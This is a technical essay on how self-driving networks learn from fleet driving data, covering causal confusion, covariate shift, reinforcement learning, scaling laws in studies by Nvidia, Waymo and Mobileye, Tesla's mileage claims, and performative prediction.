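DAgger needs human actions throughout the network's own driving. A fleet with supervised driving collects something close to this. While the system drives, the car reaches the situations that the network's steering leads to, but the fleet records a human response only when the driver takes over. Shadow mode records a human action at every moment, but only in situations that the human driver reached.

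In DAgger, the expert labels every situation the policy encounters, including those where the policy acted correctly. A driver who takes over from the policy provides labels only from that point on. If the policy makes ten decisions per second and the driver takes control 50 seconds into a one-minute drive, the recording has human actions for the last 100 decisions but none for the 500 that led up to the problem. Codevilla and colleagues note that safety drivers usually step in when they notice odd behaviour that could become dangerous.

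Faults that nobody notices go uncorrected, whereas a DAgger expert would have labelled each one. Once the driver is back in control, their steering determines what the car encounters next, so the rest of the clip is ordinary human driving again.

The bound that grows in proportion to T assumes complete labels, so it doesn't apply to takeovers. Takeovers still include recoveries from a network's real mistakes, which ordinary driving lacks.

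### Causal confusion

A network can also predict drivers' actions accurately for the wrong reason. In causal confusion, it relies on a cue that accompanies an action instead of on the action's cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network can reach a low loss on the recordings by braking whenever the light is on, but when the network drives, the light stays off until something else applies the brakes. If the developer covers the dashboard, the network has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

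The car's own past motion can act like the brake light, because a car that was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both learned from overhead images, and they were identical except that one also received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
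|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out human driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network given the recent path predicted human driving better than the one without it, but it drove little more than half as far and needed over twice as many interventions. The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the game Pong when the only change was to print a symbol for the previous move on the screen. The network given the symbol predicted held-out moves better but played worse.

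### Why more of the same video may not help

Codevilla and colleagues found a form of causal confusion that became worse as they added data. They trained networks in the CARLA simulator on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a program that knew the position of everything in the scene. In most conditions, networks trained on 10 hours did best, especially in dense traffic and in a town they had not trained in. As the amount of training data increased, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stopped and never pulled away.

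A policy trained to copy recorded drivers can learn to stay still whenever its speed is zero, so that the car never moves again after its first stop. This is called the inertia problem. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and records ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the driver's next action is to stay still. A policy that ignores the traffic light and always stays still when stopped is therefore right 99.7% of the time, and recording ten times as many red lights doesn't change that percentage.

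The remaining frame does contain the information the network needs. A network that responded to the green light would have a slightly lower loss, and more data may help it learn to do so if training gives those few frames enough weight. But if a cue always accompanies the action, as the brake light does, no number of recordings can show whether the driver was responding to it. The developer needs examples in which one occurs without the other, and has to select them, stage them or let the policy act and observe the result.

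The CARLA experiment used a small network and a town with only 2.9 kilometres of road, so the extra hours added little variety. A worldwide fleet adds far more variety, and a trigger could collect thousands of clips of cars pulling away. But Naumann and colleagues report that lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data in their Nvidia study, even though the data came from more than ten countries.

A newer experiment suggests the problem isn't confined to small networks. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained cloned policies on increasingly large samples from about 90,000 scenes of real traffic. The policies received the positions of other vehicles instead of video. Their driving improved until about 20,000 scenes and then levelled off. Larger samples helped the policies ignore distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the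 critical vehicle too late. When the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, the policies drove worse, apparently because they had come to depend on cars that should not have mattered.

Some recent driving networks include a language model that gives reasons for its choices, but these explanations do not prove that the network reasons causally. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that a better driving score may come from shortcuts in the language instead of causal reasoning.

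### Removing cues and adding recoveries

The most direct remedy for causal confusion is to withhold the misleading cue. Naumann and colleagues left the car's past positions out of their network's inputs because these can reveal its future path. They kept its current speed, acceleration and jerk, so some of the cue remained. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes a milder version in ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving network whose developers hid the past motion at random during training. Withholding history also removes useful information, since a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a van is visible only in earlier frames.

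Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This made it more likely to use visual signs of motion instead of the speed reading. The network finished more of the test drives, but some cars still failed to pull away.

To counter covariate shift, developers add examples of recovery, as Nvidia did in 2016 with shifted and rotated images. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version at comma.ai, which makes the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot. Software estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image and redraws the scene from where the car would be if it had drifted. The redrawn images are usable only within about four metres of the recorded position. Other cars don't react to the drift, and reflections and headlights look wrong at night.

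The method can also create a new misleading cue. Flaws in the image become more visible as the software shifts the view further, so a network can infer the required correction from the flaws without using the lane. Goff and colleagues make this harder by adding noise that limits how much information about each image reaches the part of the network that steers.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

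In reinforcement learning, a policy drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, such as a penalty for a collision or credit for progress. Training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. This addresses covariate shift directly because the policy trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. It can also reduce the policy's reliance on false cues, since a car that never pulls away receives no credit for progress.

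Developers often train a network to copy human drivers before using reinforcement learning, because a network that starts from random actions needs an enormous amount of practice. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage, run in a learned simulator, substantially reduced collisions and increased the share of scenarios the network completed. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy suggested using Tesla's learned simulator for reinforcement learning too, by letting the car drive for a very long time and checking that it doesn't collide with anything.

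Jeon and colleagues compared cloning with reinforcement learning alone. With at most 10,000 scenes, their reinforcement-learning policy covered 99% of the distance to its goals and had far fewer collisions and road departures than the cloned policies. The scenes had no traffic lights, and the policy received exact positions instead of images, so the result is stronger evidence that practice helps than that the policy is ready for real roads.

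The simulator limits what a policy can learn this way. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that policies trained in a learned simulator are sensitive to its errors and biases. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the policy will learn to cut in. Engineers also have to define good driving in the reward, which cloning was supposed to avoid. A reward that counts only collisions and progress doesn't encourage a car to leave a cyclist more than a few centimetres of space.

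### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the cars in a simulation. The traffic changes as the policy changes, and close encounters that are very rare in human recordings happen often. Rowe and colleagues trained driving networks this way without using any human driver's path as a target.

The team first used reinforcement learning to train a small "teacher" policy that received exact positions. The reward weights varied from car to car, so the traffic ranged from cautious to aggressive. A larger "student" network then drove every car in a simple world of boxes and lines, using only rendered camera views. For each situation the students reached, the teacher drove a separate copy of the simulation to produce the path the student should have planned. This is DAgger with a software expert in place of a human driver, who could not label every situation. Finally, the team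 retrained only the image-processing part of the student on pairs of matching real and simulated views.

They tested versions of DrivoR in HUGSIM, the photorealistic closed-loop simulator:

| Version of DrivoR | Route completed, % | Driving score | Driving score, hardest scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, human recordings | 40.5 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| One path, self-play | 49.2 | 33.2 | 24.6 |
| Many paths, human recordings | 49.8 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
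| Many paths, human recordings and simulated data | 46.4 | 38.1 | 25.8 |
| Many paths, self-play | 50.1 | 38.5 | 21.6 |

Self-play helped the simpler version a great deal and the stronger one only a little. In the hardest scenes, the network trained only on human recordings did best. HUGSIM has so few routes that small differences mean little. In self-play, a policy practises with copies of itself, so it may also learn habits that work among those copies but surprise human drivers.

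Rowe and colleagues argue that collecting more recordings doesn't by itself remove the weaknesses of cloning. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a network can reach a similar standard in one simulator without copying human paths.

### Training inside a learned simulator at comma.ai

Goff and colleagues at comma.ai combine human recordings with practice in a learned simulator. They trained the simulator on up to 400,000 one-minute clips, about 6,700 hours of driving.

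The simulator receives two seconds of real video and one second from later in the same clip, up to about nine seconds ahead. The policy then drives through the interval between them. If it drifts towards the kerb, the next generated image shows the car nearer the kerb. Part of the simulator plans a path from the car's present position to where the human driver ended up. The policy is trained to match this path at that moment, so it learns from a recovery that no human performed. Many copies of the policy drive in parallel, and training repeatedly replaces them with an improved version.

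Like DAgger, the method labels every situation the policy reaches, but the labels come from software that uses information about what happened later. Goff and colleagues compared the method with ordinary cloning and with practice in the redrawn images. They ran the driving tests in MetaDrive, a simulator they had not used for training.

| | Cloning | Practice in redrawn images | Practice in learned simulator |
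|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error against recorded paths | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The cloned policy had the lowest error against the recordings but failed most of the driving tests. The tests were simple and covered only steering, but they measured whether the policy could return to a good position after starting slightly out of place, which is the ability covariate shift should damage.

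The company then released both practised policies to 500 openpilot users for about two months. Conventional software controlled the speed, using radar and a detector for the car ahead. Drivers had the system on for 52% of the distance they travelled with the policy from the learned simulator, compared with 48% with the other policy. These figures show that people found the steering usable, but they don't measure safety, and the comparison did not include a cloned policy.

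Extending the method to speed may be harder because the simulator uses the recorded ending of each clip to generate what comes before it. In one published example, it turned a traffic light green so that the car could reach its recorded destination. This does little harm when the policy only steers, but a policy that learned to brake in this simulator might learn to drive as if red lights will turn green in time. Goff and colleagues expect the method to work for speed too, but leave testing this to future work.

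## How much driving improves with more data

A large fleet lets a developer train on far more driving than any public dataset contains. How much this helps depends on how quickly a network improves as its training data grows. Researchers at Nvidia and at Waymo measured this in 2025 by training series of similar networks on increasing amounts of driving. With more data, Nvidia's networks kept predicting paths closer to the human driver's, but their driving in simulation stopped improving early. Waymo's networks continued to drive better in simulation.

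### Power laws with a floor

In many kinds of machine learning, each doubling of the training data reduces a network's error by about the same proportion. This relationship is a power law. Often there is also a floor, a level of error that more data cannot get below as long as the network and its inputs stay the same:

error = b × x^(−c) + floor

Here x is the amount of data, b sets the height of the curve and c determines how steeply it falls. Suppose b is 1, c is 0.5 and the floor is 0.2. The error is then 0.3 with 100 hours of data, 0.25 with 400 hours and 0.225 with 1,600 hours. Each fourfold increase in data halves the part of the error above the floor, so it reduces the error by half as much as the one before.

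A floor can come from unpredictability in driving, since two good drivers may brake at different moments in the same place. It can also mean the network is too small or its inputs leave out something the driver could see. The fitted curve alone can't show which is the cause.

### Nvidia's study of 16 to 8,192 hours

Naumann and colleagues used more than 400,000 kilometres of driving. They made ten training sets, each twice the size of the one before and containing all of it. To keep test roads out of the training data, they grouped all drives that had passed through the same areas and put each group entirely into training, validation or testing. A network therefore could not score better by memorising streets, as it can on NAVSIM.

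The team's main network was small, with 18.4 million parameters. It took one front-camera image, the car's current motion and the next manoeuvre, and predicted a single path for the next three seconds. The team measured the distance between the end of this path and where the human driver ended up. This distance averaged 0.94 metres after training on 4,096 hours of data and 0.91 metres after 8,192 hours.

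| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours | Total fall since 16 hours, from the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.90 m | 0.88 m | About 42% |
| Turns | 5.2% | 1.79 m | 1.73 m | About 41% |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 1.58 m | 1.54 m | About 30% |

Lane changes improved least, and the curve for turns begins to flatten at the end of the range. The overall average obscures differences between maneuvers because it consists mostly of lane keeping. For example, when the team added cameras facing left and right, the overall error hardly changed, but on the 512-hour set the errors in turns and lane changes were 4 to 5% lower.

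### What the fitted curve predicts

Naumann and colleagues rescaled the overall error so that its highest value was 1, and fitted this curve, with x in hours:

normalised error = 1.358 × x^(−0.396) + 0.543

At 8,192 hours of data, the error is about 0.5813. More data can remove at most about 0.0383 of that (1.358 × 8,192^(−0.396)), and the remaining 0.543 is the floor.

A 1% improvement would bring the error down to 0.5755, or 0.0325 above the floor. To get there, the data must grow by a factor of (0.0383 / 0.0325)^(1/0.396), which is about 1.5. Larger improvements quickly become expensive:

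| Improvement on the error at 8,192 hours | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours |
| 6% | Roughly 3.6 million hours |
| 7% | Impossible, because it is below the floor |

The first three figures are Nvidia's. The fourth is only a rough estimate because it comes from the rounded constants above, which give 289,000 hours instead of 273,000 for the 5% improvement. Even unlimited data would reduce the error by at most 6.6% (0.0383 / 0.5813).

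The estimates are probably optimistic. When the team fitted the curve only to sets of up to 2,048 hours, the curve predicted that reaching the error measured at 8,192 hours would take only 4,793 hours, or 2,789 for turns.

Still, a large fleet could easily supply these hours. At 30 miles an hour, 273,000 hours is about 8 million miles, less than a third of the distance Tesla's customers were driving on FSD each day by late April 2026. The obstacle in this experiment was that the network no longer improved much with more driving data.

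### A larger network

The team then replaced the image-processing part of the network with one about twice as large, which brought the total to 31.5 million parameters. The new network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the best error of the old one. For lane changes, 1,815 hours were enough.

The 6.6% limit therefore comes from the small network, not from driving itself. A developer who keeps collecting video without enlarging the network will waste much of it. The experiment does not show where the next limit is, and both networks were tiny compared with some recent driving networks, which have billions of parameters.

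### Simulated driving levelled off at 256 hours

All these errors are open-loop. Naumann and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which they put networks of both sizes through two motorway scenarios with very little traffic in DRIVE Sim, Nvidia's photorealistic simulator. A conventional controller followed each predicted path, and the team measured how far the car drove before leaving the road.

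The distance increased until the training set reached 256 hours and then stayed at about one kilometre. According to the fitted curve, the small network's open-loop error fell by another 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours, but the simulated driving did not improve.

The plateau could be due to rendered images looking different from real ones, but the team altered the training images to resemble the simulator's and performance still levelled off at the same point. A larger planning component didn't help either. The team attributes the plateau partly to covariate shift, which more hours of competent driving don't remove. The cloned policies that Jeon and colleagues tested also levelled off, although they didn't take images as input.

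The researchers tested the networks in only two motorway scenarios, and not in a real car. But keeping to a lane on a quiet motorway is about the easiest driving task and by far the most common in the training data. If more recordings did not help there, a developer can't assume they will help elsewhere.

### Waymo's study of 447,000 hours

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used about 55 times as much driving, with 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. Waymo's researchers excluded every mile driven by the software and used only those its safety drivers had driven by hand.

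The networks received a summary of the scene produced by other software, rather than video. The summary gave the road layout, the traffic lights, and the position, speed and size of each road user over the past five seconds. From this, the networks predicted how eight road users, including the Waymo car, would move over the next 11 seconds.

The team trained 84 networks with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters, using seven amounts of computing. The same amount of computing can train a large network on few examples or a small one on many, so for each amount they looked for the mix with the lowest loss. The best network size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44, where C is the amount of computing. With ten times the computing, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

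For a given amount of computing, the best driving network was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and it needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues think this is partly because most driving is routine, so a network needs a lot of data to encounter less common behaviour. The small size is useful because the car's computer can run such a network quickly.

The loss followed a power law with a floor. The researchers could not tell whether the floor came from the unpredictability of traffic or from their set-up, in which many training examples overlapped and the scene summary left out much of what the sensors recorded.

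For the closed-loop test, the researchers briefly retrained the networks to plan a path for the Waymo car along a given route. They then ran the networks in 30-second simulated scenarios, chosen to be varied and interesting. Some of the simulated road users repeated recorded movements, while others reacted to the car. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled significantly farther or less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as the amount of computation used in training increased, again approaching a floor.

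Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop results can be a good guide to closed-loop performance when the network's design stays the same. They caution that their range of computing was too narrow to establish a power law for failures. Each increase in computing also changed both the network's size and the number of examples, so the result does not isolate the effect of data. A single count of failures also does not show how much of the improvement was in collisions and how much was in keeping a humanlike pace.

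Another of their experiments suggests that a fleet can also learn from the drivers around its cars. They trained networks only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on the Waymo car. Ten miles of observing others helped as much as two to three miles of the car's own driving. All the observations came from Waymo's vehicles, so the ratio may be worse for a car that has only cameras.

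### Why the two studies may disagree

| | Nvidia | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Front-camera image | Road layout, traffic lights and tracked road users |
| What increased | Data, for each network size | Computing, spent on both data and network size |
| Most driving used | 8,192 hours | About 447,000 hours |
| Simulated test | Two quiet motorway scenarios | Varied 30-second scenarios, many with other traffic |
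| Failure | Leaving the road | Causing a collision, or progress unlike the human's |
| Closed-loop result | No improvement after 256 hours | Failures kept falling |

The most obvious difference is the input. Nvidia's network trained on real images and then had to find the lane in artificial ones, whereas Waymo's networks received the same kind of scene summary in training and in simulation. Waymo's networks also had less to learn, because other software had already found the road and the vehicles.

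Waymo's method of choosing a path may have helped too. Ten times a second, the software generated 128 possible paths and picked one close to the average of the others, favoring paths that made more progress. It drove only the first tenth of a second of the chosen path. A single odd prediction therefore had little effect. Nvidia's network produced one path at a time.

The tests also measured different things. Waymo's definition of failure doesn't explicitly include leaving the road, and its scenarios ended after 30 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 900 metres in that time, so a network that drifted off a motorway after a kilometre could have passed. Nvidia's quiet scenarios couldn't show whether more data had improved how the network dealt with other cars, where Waymo's networks had the most room to improve.

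The two results are compatible. Larger networks trained on more driving got better at planning in traffic when perception was already handled, while more video alone did not make a small camera network better at staying on a motorway. Tesla's network takes in video, like Nvidia's, and has access to even more driving than Waymo's researchers used. Neither experiment covered that combination. Testing both kinds of input in the same simulator, with networks of the same size, would show which difference matters most.

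### More rare cases, or more to learn from each frame

Both studies sampled driving broadly, but in 2024 Zheng and colleagues tested a more selective approach, with 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 kinds of scenario. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, performance improved considerably when the training set included more rare scenarios. Jeon and colleagues describe the same study as showing that adding rare scenarios works better than adding random ones. CausalDrive also performed well with a carefully chosen fifth of its recordings.

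Random additions may bring so little because they mostly help in simple cases, such as driving straight. As Jeon and colleagues enlarged their training set, their cloned policies got better at anticipating the movements of other vehicles, but the improvement was much smaller for turns and reversing.

Another approach is to make the network learn more from each frame. A recorded path gives it only a few numbers to match, whereas the next camera image contains many thousands. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the driver's path and also, like a learned simulator, future images. They compared these with networks trained on paths alone, using up to 70 million frames from a private dataset. They made the comparison with networks built on two existing models for images and text, Emu3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives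 the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the human driver's path.

| Network and training | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, paths only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Emu3, paths and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, paths only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, paths and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

When the Emu3 network was trained only on paths, the last hundredfold increase in data barely reduced its error. Training it to predict images too cut the error by 29% at the largest scale. Li and colleagues conclude that image prediction increases the benefit of more data and that training on paths alone soon reaches its limit.

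The Qwen2.5-VL results support this less well. That network kept improving when trained on paths alone. At 70 million frames, adding image prediction lowered its error by only 4%, though it cut the collision rate by 16%. At 700,000 frames, image prediction raised the collision rate by 11%. The test was open-loop and had only 100 scenarios, so these results do not show whether the networks would drive better.

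The same experiments show that enlarging a network does not guarantee better driving. At 70 million training frames, a version of TransFuser, an older design, with 7 billion parameters was only 3% more accurate than one with 50 million parameters, and it had a higher collision rate.

The ranking of designs also changed with the amount of data. Li and colleagues compared three ways of producing the final path, and the ranking on NAVSIM's roughly 100,000 frames was reversed on the 70 million. A company with a fleet thus can't rely on a small public benchmark to choose its network design, even if the benchmark measures the right thing.

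### Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument

Mobileye's *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that these difficulties are built into the way networks learn from driving. The paper says they arise because many situations are rare, and because common ones often have more than one right answer while the recording shows only one.

Networks learn through many small adjustments, each based on one example or a small batch. If a rare situation makes up a share p of the examples, the network has trained on it about pT times after T examples. Each time, the adjustment pushed the network in a useful direction, and these adjustments together are called the signal.

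The other examples add noise. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the network's best answer is 50% for each. But every recording still pushes it towards one side. These pushes cancel out on average without disappearing, much as a coin tossed many times seldom lands on heads exactly half the time. Their remainder grows with √T. It is spread over the d dimensions of the input, so the part that interferes with one particular rare situation is about √(T/d). Dividing the signal by the noise gives

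signal-to-noise ratio ≈ pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the rare situation reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which takes 1/(dp²) examples. With d = 1,000 and a situation that occurs once in a million examples, the network needs a billion examples, of which 1,000 show the situation. If the situation is ten times rarer, it needs 100 billion examples, of which 10,000 show the situation. Rarer situations are harder to find and, according to this formula, also need more occurrences before the network learns them.

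To get from one situation to overall error, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to i^(−β). The smaller β is, the more of the total lies in very rare situations. If the network has learned everything down to a certain rank, its remaining error is the combined frequency of everything rarer. With T examples, that error is proportional to

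T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

Halving the error takes 16 times as much data if β is 2 (an exponent of 0.25) and 1,024 times as much if β is 1.25 (an exponent of 0.1). In their companion post on Meteor, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, reducing the loss from one in a hundred to one in a million would take 10^40 times more data and parameters.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that even checking that an end-to-end system fails less than once in a million cases takes on the order of a million cases. But if a modular system fails only when three parts fail together, and each part fails about once in a million cases, the combined rate could be around one in 10^18, and engineers could establish it by testing each part separately.

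That calculation requires the parts to fail almost independently, but an oddly shaped vehicle might confuse both the camera and the radar software. Engineers could rule this out from data alone only by searching for rare joint failures, a search the method was meant to avoid.

### How well the argument holds up

The formula comes from a very simple model. Its network has one hidden layer, and 90% of its examples are variations on a single input whose correct label is decided by a coin toss. The remaining inputs are rare and can have labels chosen independently at random, so learning one doesn't necessarily help with the others. In real driving, learning to avoid a fallen ladder probably helps a network learn to avoid a fallen mattress. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks scale even worse than their model because noise builds up across layers, but they don't test this.

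They also attribute the slow progress to "fundamental information-theoretic limits", but in their own model part of it comes from the training procedure, which developers can change. Each rare input always has the same label, so a program that stored every input with its label would need to see each one only once. Its error would fall with an exponent of (β−1)/β, twice the exponent under their training procedure. With β at 1.25, halving the error would take 32 times as much data instead of 1,024 times.

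The value of β matters a lot, but Mobileye has not published a measurement of it for driving. Setting β to 1.25 gives an exponent of exactly 0.1, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present as matching what researchers have found in practice. They cite the scaling law named after the language model Chinchilla and state that its exponents are typically below 0.1.

The original Chinchilla fit, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, does not support this. It has the form

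loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and E a floor. (This β is an exponent and has nothing to do with Mobileye's.) Both exponents are near 0.3. With an exponent of 0.3, reducing the part of the loss above the floor to a hundredth takes about 5 million times more data. That is still far too much, but Mobileye's figure for the same reduction is 10^20.

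Fitting a curve without a floor can give a much smaller exponent. In Nvidia's results, doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the total error by 2.6%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.04. In the same experiment, the exponent for the error above the floor was 0.396. In Mobileye's formula, an exponent of 0.396 would require a β of about 4.8, which means a very thin tail. But the Nvidia average is mostly lane keeping, so it can't show how fast a network learns rare situations.

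None of these exponents describes crashes. A network that copies drivers can never reduce its loss to zero, because even a perfect driver could not predict which of two safe options another driver will take. The network's rate of dangerous mistakes could fall a lot while the loss hardly changed, or stay the same while the loss improved.

The argument does explain why adding ordinary driving helps little with rare situations. The formula also implies that if a developer selects clips to make a situation ten times more common in training, the network needs a hundredth as many examples to learn it. This supports careful selection from a large fleet at least as much as it supports Mobileye's modular design.

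### Ten billion miles

In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* reports that he was replying to Paul Beisel, who had worked at Apple and Rivian and had posted about the gap between demonstrations and finished products. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) recounts that Nvidia had just announced plans to work with carmakers on autonomous driving, and that Tesla's supporters were arguing that Nvidia lacked real-world training data.

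Musk did not explain the calculation. Tesla's customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles on FSD by the end of September 2025, and Electrek reports that Musk had earlier indicated 6 billion would be enough.

Tesla's count passed 10 billion miles in early May 2026. Carscoops put it at 10.03 billion, including more than 3.7 billion in cities. Tesla did not release an unsupervised version for customers' cars. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Elluswamy gave the second quarter of 2027 as the new date. Even then, owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's managed robotaxi fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where it operates. That October, the service covered parts of six metropolitan areas and still used safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

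Within those areas, unsupervised driving has grown quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Tesla's count of robotaxi miles |
|---|---|
| Late July | More than 380,000 unsupervised |
| Early September | More than 1 million unsupervised |
| Late October | Nearly 2 million unsupervised |
| Early December | More than 10 million "autonomous" |

The July count comes from Compton (2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and the September count from James (2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The December figure may not be comparable because Tesla did not make clear whether it includes supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

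Musk called the 10 billion miles necessary, not sufficient, so the delay after May does not refute his estimate. But unsupervised driving does not always require that many miles. Tesla had removed the safety monitors from some robotaxis months before the count reached 10 billion, and Waymo was operating without drivers in ten cities after 127 million autonomous miles. Both services keep to defined areas, and Waymo's cars carry more sensors, so 10 billion miles could still be a reasonable guess for a camera-based system that has to work almost anywhere. Tesla has published no scaling curve that would let anyone check this.

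Tesla's count covers miles that customers drove with FSD switched on, which differs from the "training data" Musk described. The cars never upload data from most of those miles, and the count leaves out the manual driving that the network learns to copy.

Tesla has been vague about how much driving it trains on. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that in July 2026 Elluswamy mentioned 12 billion miles driven on FSD and more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving used for training. If a lifetime means an hour a day for 60 years, 1,000 lifetimes come to about 22 million hours, or 660 million miles at 30 miles an hour. That would be about 5% of the FSD mileage, and about 50 times as many hours as Waymo's researchers used.

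Total mileage limits how many examples of a rare event a fleet can collect. Something that happens once in a billion miles will occur about ten times in 10 billion miles. Tesla can train on those ten cases only if the cars detected and uploaded them.

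## How deployment changes the data, and whether failures stay fixed

Fleet video, unlike a fixed dataset such as nuScenes, changes with every release, because the new network does part of the driving and people adjust to it. When engineers fix a failure, they therefore have to judge the fix from recordings of driving that the fix has changed.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory of this feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinary machine learning assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution, whatever the network does. In performative prediction, deploying a network with parameters θ gives rise to its own distribution of examples, D(θ). The performative risk is the network's average loss ℓ once it is in use:

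PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with examples z drawn from D(θ)

Changing the network's parameters θ changes both the loss on each example and which examples the cars record. A company that retrains on its latest recordings accounts only for the first effect, because it treats the recordings made under the old network as fixed and finds the parameters with the lowest loss on them. If this search returns the network already in the cars, that network is performatively stable, and retraining the same way again changes nothing.

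A stable network does not always have the lowest performative risk, as Perdomo and colleagues point out, and it may not be safe either. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer can choose between two networks. Network A makes mistakes on 1% of motorway stretches and at 20% of complex junctions, while network B makes mistakes on 2% of both. Drivers with A learn to take over before complex junctions, so complex junctions make up only 1% of what the system drives. Drivers with B leave it on, so complex junctions make up 20% of what it drives.

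| | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| On driving recorded with A in the cars | 1.19% | 2% |
| On driving recorded with B in the cars | 4.8% | 2% |

A company that starts with either network, A or B, and retrains on the system's own driving will choose the same network again, so both are stable. A has the lower performative risk, 1.19% compared with 2% for B, because its drivers keep it away from the junctions. If the company removes the drivers and sends A through every junction, A's error rate rises to 4.8%.

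*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability no matter how deployment changes the data. These are methods that keep updating a model and whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The theorem gives little assurance of safety, since network A is stable too.

A developer also can't calculate in advance how a release will change the data. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) notes that samples exist only for models already deployed, so predicting the effect of a new one requires extrapolation. A company that had only released A could not learn from its recordings that drivers would trust B at junctions. It could find out by releasing B, but *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) observes that deploying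 a new model often costs far more than collecting data. With cars, deployment also exposes everyone on the road to risk.

### Where drivers switch the system on

Real drivers behave somewhat like those who have network A. The Reuters investigation in Carrier Management cites research showing that motorists often avoid using driver-assistance systems in complicated traffic, where the technology feels unsafe. According to Tesla's data, owners use FSD mostly on highways.

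When drivers handle a junction themselves, the fleet can still record it with the network in shadow mode. But these recordings don't show what would have happened if the network had kept control, including any awkward positions it might have put the car in. To find out, a developer needs test drivers who leave the system on, or a simulator.

Drivers' choices also distort a common measure of progress, the number of miles between interventions. In this invented example, the second version is twice as good as the first on every kind of road, so drivers begin to use it more in cities:

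| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per 1,000 motorway miles | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interventions per 1,000 city miles | 20 | 10 |
| Share of miles in cities | 10% | 40% |
| Miles between interventions, overall | 345 | 233 |

The overall figure falls by a third even though the network has improved everywhere. It can also rise after a bad release, if drivers lose confidence and go back to using the system only on motorways.

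### Networks trained on their own driving

When the system is driving, the recorded actions are the network's own. Training the next network to copy them as if they came from a person would preserve the old network's faults. Baniodeh and colleagues used only the miles that Waymo's safety drivers had driven by hand, citing data quality.

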